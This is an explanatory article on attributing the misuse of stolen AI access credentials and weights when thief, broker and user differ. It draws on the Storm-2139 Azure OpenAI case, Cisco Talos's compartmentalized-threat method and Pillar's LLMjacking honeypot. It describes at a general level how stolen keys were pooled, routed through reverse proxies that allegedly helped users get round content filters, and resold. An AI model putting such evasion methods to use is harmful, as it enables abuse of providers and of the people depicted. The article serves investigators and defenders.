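# Attributing the misuse of stolen AI model weights and access credentials when thief and user are different parties

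## What has to be traced when thief, broker and user are different people

In computer security, attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, with a stated degree of confidence. The answer may be a machine, an alias, a person, an organisation or a state. Attribution is already hard when one person breaks in and does the damage, and it gets harder when one party steals an AI model's weights or access credentials, a second sells them, and a third misuses them.

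In a hypothetical case, an employee of a small accounting firm leaves her API key in code that she posts publicly. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program send requests to an AI model on the provider's servers. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, bills the firm for every request made with the key. Somebody finds the key and sells it. The buyer adds it to a pool of several hundred others and rents out access by the month. One of his customers, who has never heard of the accounting firm, uses the model to write a few thousand messages for an investment fraud.

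When a victim complains, the provider looks up the requests in its log, which records the time, network address and account for each one. The account belongs to the accounting firm, and the address belongs to a server that the pool's owner rents. Every entry is accurate, but the only name in the log is the firm's, and the firm neither stole the key nor wrote to the victims.

This case involves four roles. The *thief* is the party that first takes the key without permission. The *broker* buys, pools, resells or rents out what the thief took. The *downstream user* is whoever uses the key after a transfer, in this case the fraudster. The *account holder* is the legitimate customer whose key was stolen. One person can fill two of these roles, and a chain can have several brokers.

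Investigators faced a version of this problem long before AI models were for sale. In *Untangling attribution*, Clark and Landau (2010) argued that the "attribution problem" is really several problems, and that the worst is the multi-stage attack, in which an attacker breaks into computer B, uses it to break into computer C, and attacks D from there. The owners of B and C are victims themselves, so identifying them does little to identify the attacker. An investigator has to trace the network addresses back from D to the attacker's own machine. Clark and Landau did wonder whether the owners of computers like B and C should bear some minor responsibility, to encourage better security. The accounting firm is in much the same position as the owner of B.

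In their example, the chain ends at a single attacker who did all of it. With resale, the investigator has two trails to follow, and they meet only at the broker. Following the traffic back from the fraudulent messages leads to the broker's server and then, with luck, to the broker's customer. It doesn't lead to the thief, because he never sent the model a request. To find him, the investigator has to trace the key from the pool to whoever sold it, and from the seller to the code where the thief picked it up.

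The broker also has no reason to help with tracing. Clark and Landau point out that honest web services work in chains too. A sends B a request, B calls on C to do part of it, and C never learns who A is. Normally B answers for its customers, so if something goes wrong, C can complain to B and B can complain to A. A broker in stolen access is in B's position but doesn't answer for its customers.

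### Keys and weights

If the thief had taken the model itself, they would have its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement.

When a provider revokes a stolen access credential, such as a key, password, token or logged-in session, every copy stops working at once. Until then, each request has to pass through the provider's servers, where it can leave a record. If the weights themselves are stolen, the developer cannot disable them on somebody else's computer, and the requests and answers never leave that computer. The seller also keeps a copy of the weights and can sell it again to people who have no connection with one another.

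The missing evidence therefore tends to differ between keys and weights. A provider may know in detail what the downstream user did with a key but not how the key got out. After a theft of weights, the developer may find traces of the break-in on its own network but learn nothing about how the weights are used, unless a suspect model turns up in public and someone can compare it with the original.

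### How far an answer reaches, and how sure it has to be

Herbert Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine an attack came from, the person pressing the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Clark and Landau similarly distinguish machines, persons and larger bodies such as states. The alias is a useful addition for stolen goods sold in online markets, since a trading name may be all that a buyer learns about a seller.

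A machine is usually the easiest of these to identify. An internet address, like a street address, gives a location but not the name of the person who lives there. An internet company's billing records can connect the address to a customer, if the company keeps them and the investigator can legally get them. Even then, a whole household may share the address, or it may belong to an airport lounge. If the address belongs to a rented server, as in the invented case, the investigator next needs the hosting company's registration records and logs, which may be in a country whose authorities have no interest in the matter.

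An alias links several acts to one actor without revealing who that is. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe an investigation that traced an alias to an arm of a state. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with the handle "cpyy", which he had connected to a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration data tied the handle to a real name. An online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats, equipment and buildings. He used these pictures to work out an address in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but they add that the security firms FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

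That attribution worked because the handle, the name and the photographs all belonged to one man who had taken part in the break-ins himself. If "cpyy" had only sold passwords, the same detective work would have led investigators to the seller and his employer, but not to the buyer.

Rid and Buchanan also observe that attribution becomes less certain as it moves from how an intruder got in to who ordered the intrusion and why. Forensic traces can often settle the first question, which is narrow, but the second requires competing hypotheses and a good deal of judgement. They want analysts to express this uncertainty in the graded language that intelligence services use for estimates, and they quote the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, who described an estimate as "the next best thing to knowing". In this language, a phrase like "high confidence" grades a judgement that later evidence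 may overturn.

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person. An FBI agent told Clark and Landau that tracing network packets does not meet that standard, and that "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person". A trace is still valuable to the police because it may lead to a house and a search warrant, but what officers find in the house, or where the money went, more often persuades a jury. Intelligence agencies and diplomats may need to identify only the state behind an intrusion. Their evidence does not have to hold up in court, and they may never publish it.

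In a resale chain each link has its own answer to both questions. An investigator might be nearly certain which server forwarded the fraudulent requests, fairly confident which alias ran it, and have no candidate at all for the thief. Progress on one link does not carry over to the next. A signed confession from the person who took the accounting firm's key would not help to convict the fraudster, unless the thief happened to know him. (What the law requires against each of them is a separate matter.)

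### The Diamond Model and its blind spot

Analysts who study break-ins have a standard way to organize what they know, the Diamond Model of intrusion analysis, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. The model has four corners: the adversary, the capability (malware and techniques), the infrastructure (servers, domains and addresses) and the victim. Analysts use it mainly for "pivoting", which means moving from a known corner to an unknown one and adding to the adversary's profile with each step. For example, an analyst might start with a suspicious address, find the domain that leads to it, look up who registered the domain, discover that the same registrant owns five others, and find new malware on those.

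Rid and Buchanan complained that the mathematics attached to the model may make it look more precise than it is. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, raised a more basic problem in May 2025, in *Defining a new methodology for modeling and tracking compartmentalized threats*. In a "compartmentalized" attack, separate groups carry out separate stages, and pivoting goes wrong when the things an analyst finds together belong to different people.

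Talos illustrates this with four imaginary actors. Actor A wants to harvest private data from other people's computers. He gets malware from a developer, B, and pays C, who runs a distribution network, a fee for every computer C infects. A notices that one of the infected computers is at a valuable company, and he sells access to it to a ransomware gang, D. An analyst who looks for other activity on C's servers will find several other kinds of malware, which C is spreading for other customers. If the analyst adds all of it to A's profile, the profile will include malware A never had and victims he never targeted.

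The accounting firm's key would cause the same confusion. An analyst who pivots on the broker's server will find several hundred stolen keys and the requests of every customer. These come from a number of thieves and users who all dealt with the same broker. Treating them as one diamond would wrongly attribute the thefts from hundreds of companies, and every kind of misuse in the log, to a single criminal.

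Talos proposes drawing a separate diamond for each actor and adding a "Relationship Layer" between them. Lines between corners are labelled "purchased from", "handover from" or "leaked from", for example, and a line between two adversaries might be labelled "commercial relationship". In the example, D's access to the victim is marked as purchased from A, so that the analyst doesn't attribute the tools used in the initial break-in to D. Talos also says that analysts, who used to assume one actor unless something suggested otherwise, may now have to assume several until they can prove there was only one.

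Analysts can record a handover in the new layer, but they still have to detect it. Talos lists possible signs: a long quiet spell after the first activity, a new connection to a different control server, an abrupt change in the intruder's habits, or an advertisement on a criminal forum that matches the victim's size and industry. It treats each sign as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

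### ToyMaker and Cactus

Initial access brokers sell access to other people's networks. A typical broker also does the break-in, so in the terms used here he is both thief and broker. In a companion post, Cisco Talos classified these groups by motive (financial, state-sponsored or opportunistic) and by how much seller and buyer know about each other. A financially motivated seller may unknowingly supply a government's hackers. An espionage group may pass its access to a ransomware gang, hoping the gang's activity will confuse investigators.

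Talos tested its approach on a 2023 intrusion at a critical-infrastructure company, which it had already described day by day. An intruder got in through a known flaw in an internet-facing server, created an account called "support", and ran a free forensic tool that copies a computer's memory, from which passwords can be extracted. Two days later the intruder installed a backdoor that Talos calls LAGTOY. The intruder was active for six days in all, and then little happened for about three weeks. Then somebody logged in with the stolen passwords, mapped the network, began packing up sensitive files on the fourth day, and by the twelfth was creating accounts to deploy ransomware.

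Talos recognised the later activity as the work of Cactus, a gang that steals a company's data and encrypts it, and named the earlier intruder ToyMaker. Talos had at first suspected spying, because the intruder used its own tools and none of the common criminal ones. Once Cactus appeared, there were three possibilities: Cactus had done everything, two unrelated groups had broken into the same company, or the two groups were connected.

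| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Known flaw in a server | Passwords stolen in the first wave |
| Tools | Custom-made, including LAGTOY | Mostly off the shelf |
| What it took | Credentials only | Sensitive files, apparently including customer data |
| Control servers | Its own | Different ones, with no overlap |

The differences suggest that more than one group was involved. So does the pause, since extortion gangs usually exploit a break-in quickly. It is even stranger that nobody used the custom backdoor after it was installed. Talos says it may have been a backup in case the passwords stopped working, but thinks it more likely that the group that installed it took no further part in the attack.

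None of that connects the two groups, since two unrelated groups could have found the same unpatched server a month apart. Coincidence is hard to believe because the second wave began with credentials stolen in the first. But a single group returning after a break could also have used those credentials, so Talos needed one body of evidence to show that the actors were different and another to show that they were linked.

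A third kind of evidence came from outside the case. LAGTOY was the same program that the security company Mandiant had tied to a group it calls UNC961, whose break-ins had often come before ransomware attacks by others. With this evidence added, Talos assessed with high confidence that ToyMaker had given Cactus its way in. In its earlier post, Talos had only medium confidence that ToyMaker was a broker working for money.

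The two posts differ on one detail. The later one says that the first intruders, before they left, deleted the account they had created, and cites this as a sign of separate actors. The earlier one lists the deletion of the "support" account among Cactus's own clean-up commands. If the earlier post is right, the deletion isn't evidence of separate actors, but the passwords, the tools and the pause are enough to support that conclusion.

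Talos could not document the deal between ToyMaker and Cactus. It inferred a transfer from the reused passwords and a sale from ToyMaker's history, and it took the three-week gap as a sign that ToyMaker had to find a buyer. The evidence doesn't show whether money changed hands, whether the two groups communicated directly or whether another middleman was involved. ToyMaker and Cactus are also labels for groups, and Talos didn't name anyone in either. These findings are enough for a defender, since a company that finds LAGTOY on its machines now knows to expect ransomware, but a prosecutor would need much more evidence.

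Talos also had the advantage that both groups had worked inside the same company's network, so one team could compare the two waves. The pursuers of a stolen API key lack this advantage when the theft and the misuse strike different companies, because nobody starts with evidence of both. Rid and Buchanan mention an early example. In 2011 intruders emailed a booby-trapped spreadsheet to employees of the security firm RSA and went on to compromise SecurID, a log-in system that RSA sold to governments and businesses. A later break-in at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin reportedly used what they had taken. In the invented case, the accounting firm can examine how its key got out and the provider can examine the requests made with it, but the broker has the records that would connect the two.

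## Storm-2139: Azure OpenAI keys stolen, pooled and resold

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that its customers' API keys were being used to make images that violated its rules. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft's investigators concluded that they had been stolen. These companies were in much the same position as the hypothetical accounting firm, except that Microsoft pursued the intermediaries.

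Microsoft sued in December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, with claims ranging from computer fraud to racketeering. It didn't yet know who the defendants were, so it listed ten "John Does", the placeholder that American courts accept in such cases. By 27 February 2025 it could name four people, and did so in Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Most of what the public knows about the case comes from that document. Microsoft wrote it to win a lawsuit, and its statements about the defendants are allegations, not a court's findings. It is also a draft, and one sentence about how long the scheme lasted still ends in an incomplete date, "January 2025 DATE".

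Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and has also used the name FizzDogg. The company alleges that the group gathered stolen keys, wrote software that let people with little technical skill use them, and sold access. Customers made thousands of harmful images, including intimate pictures of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft dates the main activity from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, and says it would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys.

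### The path of one request

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud computers through the Azure OpenAI Service. One of those models, DALL·E, makes an image from a written description (a prompt). A paying customer's program sends the prompt with an API key, which on Azure is 52 random characters, and gets back the image's web address. Storm-2139's customers had no key of their own, so their requests, according to Microsoft, reached the service indirectly.

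A request started in de3u, a program that ran on the user's own computer and had a simple form for the prompt. The developers distributed the code through a page on Rentry, a site where anyone can post text, so they didn't need to run a web server, which could have recorded who typed what. The only record at this first stage was therefore on the user's machine, and Microsoft doesn't claim to have examined any of these machines.

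de3u passed the request to a reverse proxy, a server that forwards many users' requests under credentials it holds, so that the provider sees the server and not the users. The group's software for this was called oai-reverse-proxy. Between them, the two programs put together a request that looked like a real customer's, with a stolen key and the technical details that tell Azure which customer's copy of the model to use. (Microsoft says the software also helped users get round its content filters.) The proxy logged the prompts, and when Azure refused to make an image it logged the refusal as well. It had to send each answer back to the right person, so it must have handled the user's network address too, at least briefly. This was probably the most useful record in the whole chain, and the suspects were the ones who kept it.

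The request then went from the proxy through a Cloudflare tunnel. Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites, and its tunnel service lets a customer connect a server to its network without giving the server a public address. An outsider who traces the traffic therefore tends to reach Cloudflare rather than the server behind it. Cloudflare would presumably know which account had set up the tunnel, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it asked Cloudflare.

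Because the stolen key was valid, Azure treated the request as the customer's and charged the customer for it. To detect abuse, Microsoft stores prompts and the resulting images for up to thirty days, unless it has allowed a customer to switch this off. Microsoft could therefore see what the user had asked for and what the model had produced, but it filed these records under the customer whose key came with the request. Microsoft alleges that the scheme began before July 2024, but by the time it noticed anything in late July, it would normally have deleted prompts from before late June.

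Azure then returned the web address of the image. The proxy fetched the image and saved a copy on a computer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, before sending the result on to the user. That computer was in Virginia, which Microsoft used as one of its arguments for suing there. A store of images in an American data centre is useful to investigators because a court can order the company to hand it over. Amazon should also have had billing details for the account, but they may not lead to the right person. Microsoft lists Amazon among the companies that the group victimised, without explaining how, so the account may not have been in the real user's name.

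The last record was in the image file. Azure labels every image with the Azure OpenAI Service as its source, using C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. The copy at Amazon kept this label, but the group's system could strip the original metadata and insert its own. Without the label, an image's metadata would no longer point to Microsoft. De3u's replacement metadata might point to the tool, to someone who knew what to look for. By Microsoft's description, neither the original metadata nor the replacement identified the person who typed the prompt.

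As in the accounting firm's case, the two trails met only at the broker, here the proxy's operators. To identify a particular user, Microsoft needed the operators' records or a careless disclosure by the user.

### Creators, providers and users

In a blog post on the same day, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft divided the network into three groups. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images. In the terms used earlier, the providers were brokers and the users were downstream users, but Microsoft had no separate category for thieves.

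The complaint uses a simpler division between "infrastructure providers" and end users. The table shows which group Microsoft placed each person in and how far it had identified them.

| Defendant or alias | Apparent location | Alleged part | How far identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia, "Fiz" (formerly Doe 1) | Iran | Controlled de3u's web page and code, and stolen Azure keys | Named |
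| Doe 2 | Illinois | Had access to a reverse-proxy tool | Known to Microsoft, not named, dropped from the suit |
| Doe 3, "Sekrit" | Austria | Linked to a domain in the proxy network | Alias and country |
| Ricky Yuen, "cg-dot" | Hong Kong | Wrote a version of the proxy for Google's cloud | Named |
| Alan Krysiak, "Drago" | United Kingdom | Had proxy domains, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Azure and other services | Named |
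| Phát Phùng Tấn, "Asakuri" | Vietnam | Much the same as Krysiak | Named |
| Does 4–7, "dazz", "jorge", "jawajawaable", "1phlgm" | Not given | Made prohibited images, including intimate images of celebrities | Aliases only |
| Does 8–10 | Argentina, Paraguay, Denmark | Used the stolen access, apparently without making prohibited content | Countries only |

The roles are less clear than the three categories suggest. Microsoft called the four named men the "primary developers" of the tools, and Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) repeated the description. But the chart in Microsoft's post lists only Yuen as a creator and the other three as providers. Unlike the other three, Yuen is accused by Microsoft of supplying technology but not of entering Azure himself. The version of the proxy that Microsoft describes as his used what appear to be stolen Google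 keys.

The investigation got furthest in identifying the middlemen and least far with the users who typed the prompts. Microsoft lists the four users it accuses of making the worst images only by alias, with no country. For three others, who apparently made nothing prohibited, it gives a country for each but no alias. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. The first group may have turned up as names in a chat channel or a log and the second as network addresses, but that is a guess.

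Seven is also a small number of users. One of the people who later wrote to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500.

### From aliases to names

When Microsoft first sued, it could describe the defendants only by the websites and tools they used, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. Microsoft believed at least three of them were providers living outside the United States. Domains and servers are a poor guide to where their owner lives, and if Microsoft meant Does 1 to 3, it was wrong about Doe 2, who turned out to live in Illinois.

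Code repositories, where programmers store and share their work online, were more helpful. The code for de3u was in a GitHub account called "notfiz", and Yuen's version of the proxy was in one called "cg-dot". This ties the tools to aliases fairly firmly, because whoever published the code had control of the account. The complaint doesn't explain how Microsoft connected aliases to names, except to say that it learned the identities through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can use the court's authority to obtain evidence, including from companies that aren't part of the case, which is a practical reason to sue people whose names you don't know.

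Through the lawsuit, Microsoft also obtained a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed it to seize a website it called instrumental to the operation. Steven Masada, in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, a January 2025 post for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, presented the seizure partly as a way to gather evidence about who was behind the service and how they made money from it. Microsoft hasn't published what it found on the site, so outsiders can't tell how much the later identification relied on it.

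After the court made the filings public on 10 January 2025, Microsoft saw the group begin to discuss them in channels it was already monitoring. People speculated about who the John Does were. One anonymous poster wrote that "fiz" had leaked his own name on Git and Replit, two programming tools, and joked that the name wasn't Arianna or Ariel but Arian. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with "arian" in its address. Microsoft published screenshots of the conversation and of Arian Yadegarnia's profile.

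This is much like the search for the man behind "cpyy". The LinkedIn page is weak evidence because it had no posts or followers, and anyone can set up such a page in any name. A name left in old code would be better evidence, because Fiz would have put it there himself before he had any reason to mislead people, but the public has only the anonymous poster's word that he did. It is also unclear whether Microsoft learned the name from this conversation or already knew it and published the conversation as an illustration.

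### What the accusations are worth

Members of the group also posted the names, personal information and in some cases photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, who then received emails. Microsoft says that several came from suspected members of Storm-2139 who wanted to blame somebody else, and it published two of them.

One message is dated 11 January, the day after the filings became public. Its writer advised the lawyers to "look for a guy named drago", who he said was using and selling Azure access. The other, longer message points to a Discord server and a website where Azure keys were for sale. It also includes a Discord ID, a link to the proxy software and several aliases, among them versions of Drago and Asakuri. Its writer offered to provide more information. According to CyberScoop, Krysiak allegedly ran the Discord server, and the asking price was over $100.

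Both emails are anonymous, and there are good reasons to distrust them. A writer who feared being one of the John Does would have a motive to send the lawyers after somebody else, as would a competitor. The group had evidently read the court papers closely enough to find the lawyers' contact details, so an accuser could easily have fitted his story to what Microsoft already alleged. Both emails mention Drago, but that means little unless two people wrote them independently.

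The longer email is still useful because an investigator can check most of it without trusting the writer, by looking at what the Discord server offers, comparing the software with the code that sent requests to Azure, and asking a court to order Discord to identify the account. If the details hold up, the writer's motive no longer matters much. By the end of February both Krysiak and Tấn were defendants. Microsoft links Yadegarnia to a numbered Doe in its first complaint but does not do so for either of them, so the emails may well have helped bring them into the case. The emails may also have confirmed what Microsoft had already worked out.

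The longer email should have worried Microsoft, though, because its writer told the lawyers, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything." "These guys do," he added, calling the sellers "the real enterprise". Microsoft describes the emails as a sign that members were turning on one another, but they could equally be a sign that there were two groups, one that wrote the software and perhaps ran it for its own amusement, and another that built a business on it.

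The complaint doesn't rule out two separate groups. Microsoft alleges that the defendants formed a single enterprise, as its racketeering claim requires, but the only personal tie it mentions is that "at least two" of them are known associates. Otherwise it relies heavily on their use of the same software, and people who have never met can use the same code. Its lawyers listed five defendants as sellers of access but joined them with "and/or", so the allegation would be true even if only one of them sold it. If there were two groups, Microsoft has merged them, which is the mistake Cisco Talos warned about. The email's writer had his own reasons for dividing the group in two, but his version fits the published facts about as well as Microsoft's does.

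### Where did the keys come from?

On the theft itself, Microsoft has given two accounts. In January Masada wrote that the group had exploited customer credentials "scraped from public websites", and attributed this to the court filings. The February blog post repeats the claim, with "public sources" in place of "public websites". But in the complaint that Microsoft filed on the day of the February post, it says that the precise manner in which the defendants obtained all of the keys "is unknown". (CyberScoop quotes the scraping claim as coming from the original complaint, but the words are those of the February post.)

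The two accounts may be compatible, because "all" could mean that Microsoft knew where some of the keys came from but not others. The complaint describes scraping as using programs to search public code for keys, and adds that thieves also take keys in data breaches. A footnote says that at least one defendant has a history of activity on a known website for trading breached data, which would be irrelevant if scraping accounted for every key. The blog post seems to have taken a likely explanation for some of the keys and applied it to all of them.

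If the defendants scraped the keys themselves, they were both thieves and brokers, and Microsoft has already identified the people responsible for the theft. If they bought the keys from someone who had broken into the customers' systems, at least one more person was involved, and nobody has identified that person even by an alias. In the complaint, Microsoft mostly treats the defendants as the thieves and alleges "systematic API Key theft". But it also warns that they would probably resume their attacks "upon coming into possession of additional stolen customer credentials", which might describe people who buy stolen keys.

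In the longer email, the writer says that the people running the proxies steal the keys and lie about them being donations. If users believed the lie, some may not have known the keys were stolen. But this claim comes from the same anonymous writer with the same motives, and it is the hardest part of his email to check.

To settle the matter, an investigator would have to find out whether and when the customer had published each stolen key, and compare that date with the first unauthorised request. If a key had never been in public code, somebody probably got it by breaking in or from an insider. Even if a key had been public for months, the thief would remain unidentified, because anyone could have copied it, including several unrelated people. Microsoft has published no such comparison. It knew which customers' keys the group had used, so it was better placed than anybody else to begin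 one, but it would have needed those customers' help to finish.

### After February 2025

When Microsoft named the four men, it said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It had already dropped its claims against Doe 2, while keeping the right to refile them, to avoid interfering with a possible prosecution. It also withheld the identity of a person in Florida because of potential criminal investigations. That person doesn't clearly match anyone in the complaint.

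The outcome of the case is unclear. It has the number 1:24-cv-02323 and went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff. Law360's docket summary page, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), gives the filing date as 19 December 2024 and showed no judgment as of December 2025. The page may be incomplete, so this is weak evidence that the case was still open.

Microsoft's list of its past operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, is more telling. In July 2026 its entry on FizzDogg said the court order had cut off the group's revenue, but mentioned no arrest, charge or judgment. The same page does report such outcomes for other groups. Microsoft acted against Fake ONNX, a seller of phishing kits, only a month before it sued Storm-2139, and the page reports that an Egyptian court sentenced Fake ONNX members to two to three years in prison in February 2026. It also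 reports arrests in Nigeria about three months after Microsoft acted against RaccoonO365, another phishing operation. The lack of any such report for FizzDogg suggests that no prosecution had become public by July 2026, although there could be a sealed or foreign case that the page doesn't mention.

If the civil case ends in a judgment, it may be a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendants never respond. The court then generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims without hearing the other side. In an earlier suit by Microsoft against two John Does, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction. A default judgment in this case would help Microsoft keep control of the domains, but it would not make it any more certain that Fiz is Arian Yadegarnia, or that he and Drago ever worked together.

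## Silver.inc and the market in hijacked AI access

In May 2024, shortly before Microsoft noticed the trade it accuses Storm-2139 of running, the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" for using someone else's AI account or model server without permission, at their expense. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.) TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers* described the incident behind Sysdig's first report. An intruder exploited a known flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied cloud credentials that might give access to AI services. In some cases, according to Wiz's *LLMjacking via Laravel exploitation*, the thieves ran a script that checked which AI services a credential would open without sending any of them a prompt, probably to avoid notice. A thief who meant to resell the credentials would have reason to run a similar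 check.

Sysdig's follow-up that September, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), described the people using the stolen access. Sysdig could read some of their prompts because some intruders hadn't checked whether the victim's cloud account was logging them. About 95% of those prompts were role-play, mostly sexual. Some users just wanted a free model, but there was also a market among people banned by AI companies and people in sanctioned countries.

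One prompt contained a Russian student's degree project, a chatbot that would show students their timetables and marks. From the names in it, Sysdig placed the user at a Russian university. It called him "the attacker", but it also believed that he was reaching Claude, Anthropic's model, through a bot outside Russia that passed on his prompts with stolen Amazon credentials. He may have been only a customer, and he may not have known that the credentials were stolen. In the Storm-2139 case Microsoft got furthest with the middlemen, whereas here Sysdig had a downstream user almost by name and no name for the thief or the bot's operator. (Even then, a classmate or a paid essay-writer could have pasted in the text.)

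Intruders can easily destroy clues of this sort. Sysdig also saw them switch off the log that stores prompts and answers. A separate Amazon log still shows that somebody used a model and which model it was, but not what they typed.

### Pillar's decoy

Pillar Security, an AI-security company, tried to observe an earlier stage of the trade by running a honeypot, a decoy system that records what attackers do, from December 2025 to January 2026. The decoy imitated mistakes that companies often make with AI systems, such as leaving a model server without a password or a test machine on a public address. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported about 35,000 "attack sessions" and traced some of the activity to a business called silver.inc.

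The 35,000 sessions came from several actors, and neither version of Cohen and Fogel's report gives a count for silver.inc alone. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel had no confirmed link between that campaign and silver.inc. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* nevertheless presented all 35,000 sessions as part of a campaign "led by a hacker known as Hecker". The longer version of the report also says the sessions took place over 40 days, although its average of 972 a day implies 36.

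The person who uses an AI honeypot may not be the person who found it. In August 2026 a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center's diary, in a post that OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reposted, described an AI honeypot that somebody had added to a list of "free" models. The honeypot then received a real programming session, including its history and file contents. The sender presumably thought the service was genuine. Almost any visit to a honeypot is suspicious because it has no legitimate users, but an investigator who treated this session as an attack would have blamed a downstream user for the actions of the broker who listed it.

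### From scan to sale

Cohen and Fogel describe a supply chain with three stages. In the scanning stage, bots search the internet for AI servers that will answer anybody. The operation also uses Shodan and Censys, two public search engines for internet-connected devices. In the validation stage, a server checks which models each AI server found offers, how good the answers are, and whether it accepts the dummy keys that developers use for testing. In the resale stage, silver.inc sells access. It called itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway" and offered models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

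Many of the targets had no key to steal. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, requires no password by default, and researchers have counted roughly 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. Someone who uses one leaves no leaked credential to trace and no account holder's name in the log. In the accounting firm's case, an investigator could at least ask who had seen the key, but anyone who looked for an open server could have found and used it.

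Open Ollama servers can't have supplied everything that silver.inc sold, either. They mostly run models that anyone can download, while the newest paid models from OpenAI and Anthropic require somebody's account. Silver.inc could have gained access to those models through a company's unprotected gateway (a server through which staff share the company's accounts), stolen keys, or free trial credits. Cohen and Fogel don't say how much of the access it sold came from each source.

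The evidence linking validation to sale is also weaker than it looks. The only connection Cohen and Fogel spell out is that the validating server was in a block of 256 addresses in the Netherlands that silver.inc also used. A test purchase would have been better evidence. If Pillar had bought access from silver.inc, sent an unusual sentence through it and seen that sentence arrive at the decoy, there would be little doubt that silver.inc was selling what the validator had found. This might have taken many attempts, and Pillar would have had to pay the suspects. Cohen and Fogel don't mention trying it.

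### The evidence against "Hecker"

Cohen and Fogel claim "complete attribution" of the marketplace to an actor called Hecker, also known as Sakuya and LiveGamer101. Their evidence varies a good deal in quality.

Silver.inc's administration page displayed the greeting "Hiii I'm Hecker". Only someone with control of the page could have put it there, so it ties the name to the site, much as a GitHub account tied "cg-dot" to a version of Storm-2139's proxy. It is the best evidence on the list, but it could still be a joke, a false lead, or the nickname of a developer who built the page for somebody else. "Hecker" is also an old joke spelling of "hacker", so another account with that name may belong to someone else. Neither version of the report explains how Hecker came to be identified as Sakuya or LiveGamer101.

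Silver.inc had the same Cloudflare name servers and mail records as nexeonai.com, a service that people had publicly accused of knocking its competitors offline. Name servers direct a browser to the right machine for a site. Cloudflare usually assigns the same pair to domains in one account, but it draws the pairs from a limited pool, so many unrelated domains also share them.

The mail records are DMARC records, which set out how other mail systems should treat forged messages. If both records directed reports to the same private mailbox, the two sites would almost certainly have a common owner. If they contained only the same standard setting, the match would be very weak evidence, because many sites copy that setting from the same instructions. Cohen and Fogel don't print the records, so it's unclear which case applies. Even proof of a common owner would only connect the two websites,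 without revealing who Hecker is. The accusation against nexeonai.com is about the site's behaviour, so it doesn't help identify anyone either.

Silver.inc rented from a "bulletproof" host, one that ignores complaints, and Cohen and Fogel count thousands of abuse reports against it. Silver.inc's operator probably chose such a host because they expected complaints. But many other people rent from these hosts, which weakens the argument that Silver.inc ran the validating server because both were in the same block of 256 addresses. The more criminals there are in that block, the more likely it is that the server belonged to another of them.

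The validation attempts came, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operation either watches public scan results or runs its own scans. If silver.inc reads Shodan, the scanner is a lawful company that may not know silver.inc exists.

The interval may not show a connection. At 972 sessions a day, the decoy received about 40 an hour, so almost anything that happened to it would have followed a scan by a few hours. Other people were also targeting AI proxies at the time. ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Misconfigured Proxies to Access LLM Services* summarises a separate count of over 91,000 sessions against them, in a campaign that began in late December 2025. A response within hours is not unusual either. When the research group Entro Labs deliberately leaked working Amazon keys, strangers began to test them after 17 minutes on average, GBHackers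 (2025) reported, although a leaked key isn't quite the same bait as an open server. Pillar could have learned more by running several decoys and keeping some out of Shodan and Censys. If the validator had found the hidden ones too, silver.inc would probably have been using its own scanner.

### One actor or three?

Cohen and Fogel leave it unclear how many actors there were. In their blog post, they describe "three interconnected threat actors". In the longer version, they write that the whole chain is "operated by threat actor 'Hecker'", but a note at the end mentions "three coordinated threat actors". Techzine repeated the count of three. SecurityWeek called them "entities", which could mean three sets of machines with one owner. Hackread wrote of "an individual", although several people can share an alias or pass it on.

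Under Cisco Talos's method, analysts would draw a separate diamond for each stage until they had evidence of a link. The published evidence ties the marketplace to an alias and makes its link to the validator plausible, but it barely narrows down who ran the scanners.

Silver.inc doesn't seem to have publicly denied the attribution. Cohen and Fogel don't mention asking it for comment, and Hackread and Techzine don't quote any. Its silence proves little, since a seller of hijacked access has good reason to keep quiet. No one has published independent confirmation either. Morin (2026) repeated the attribution in *LLMjacking*, written for Sysdig, but she was summarising other people's research.

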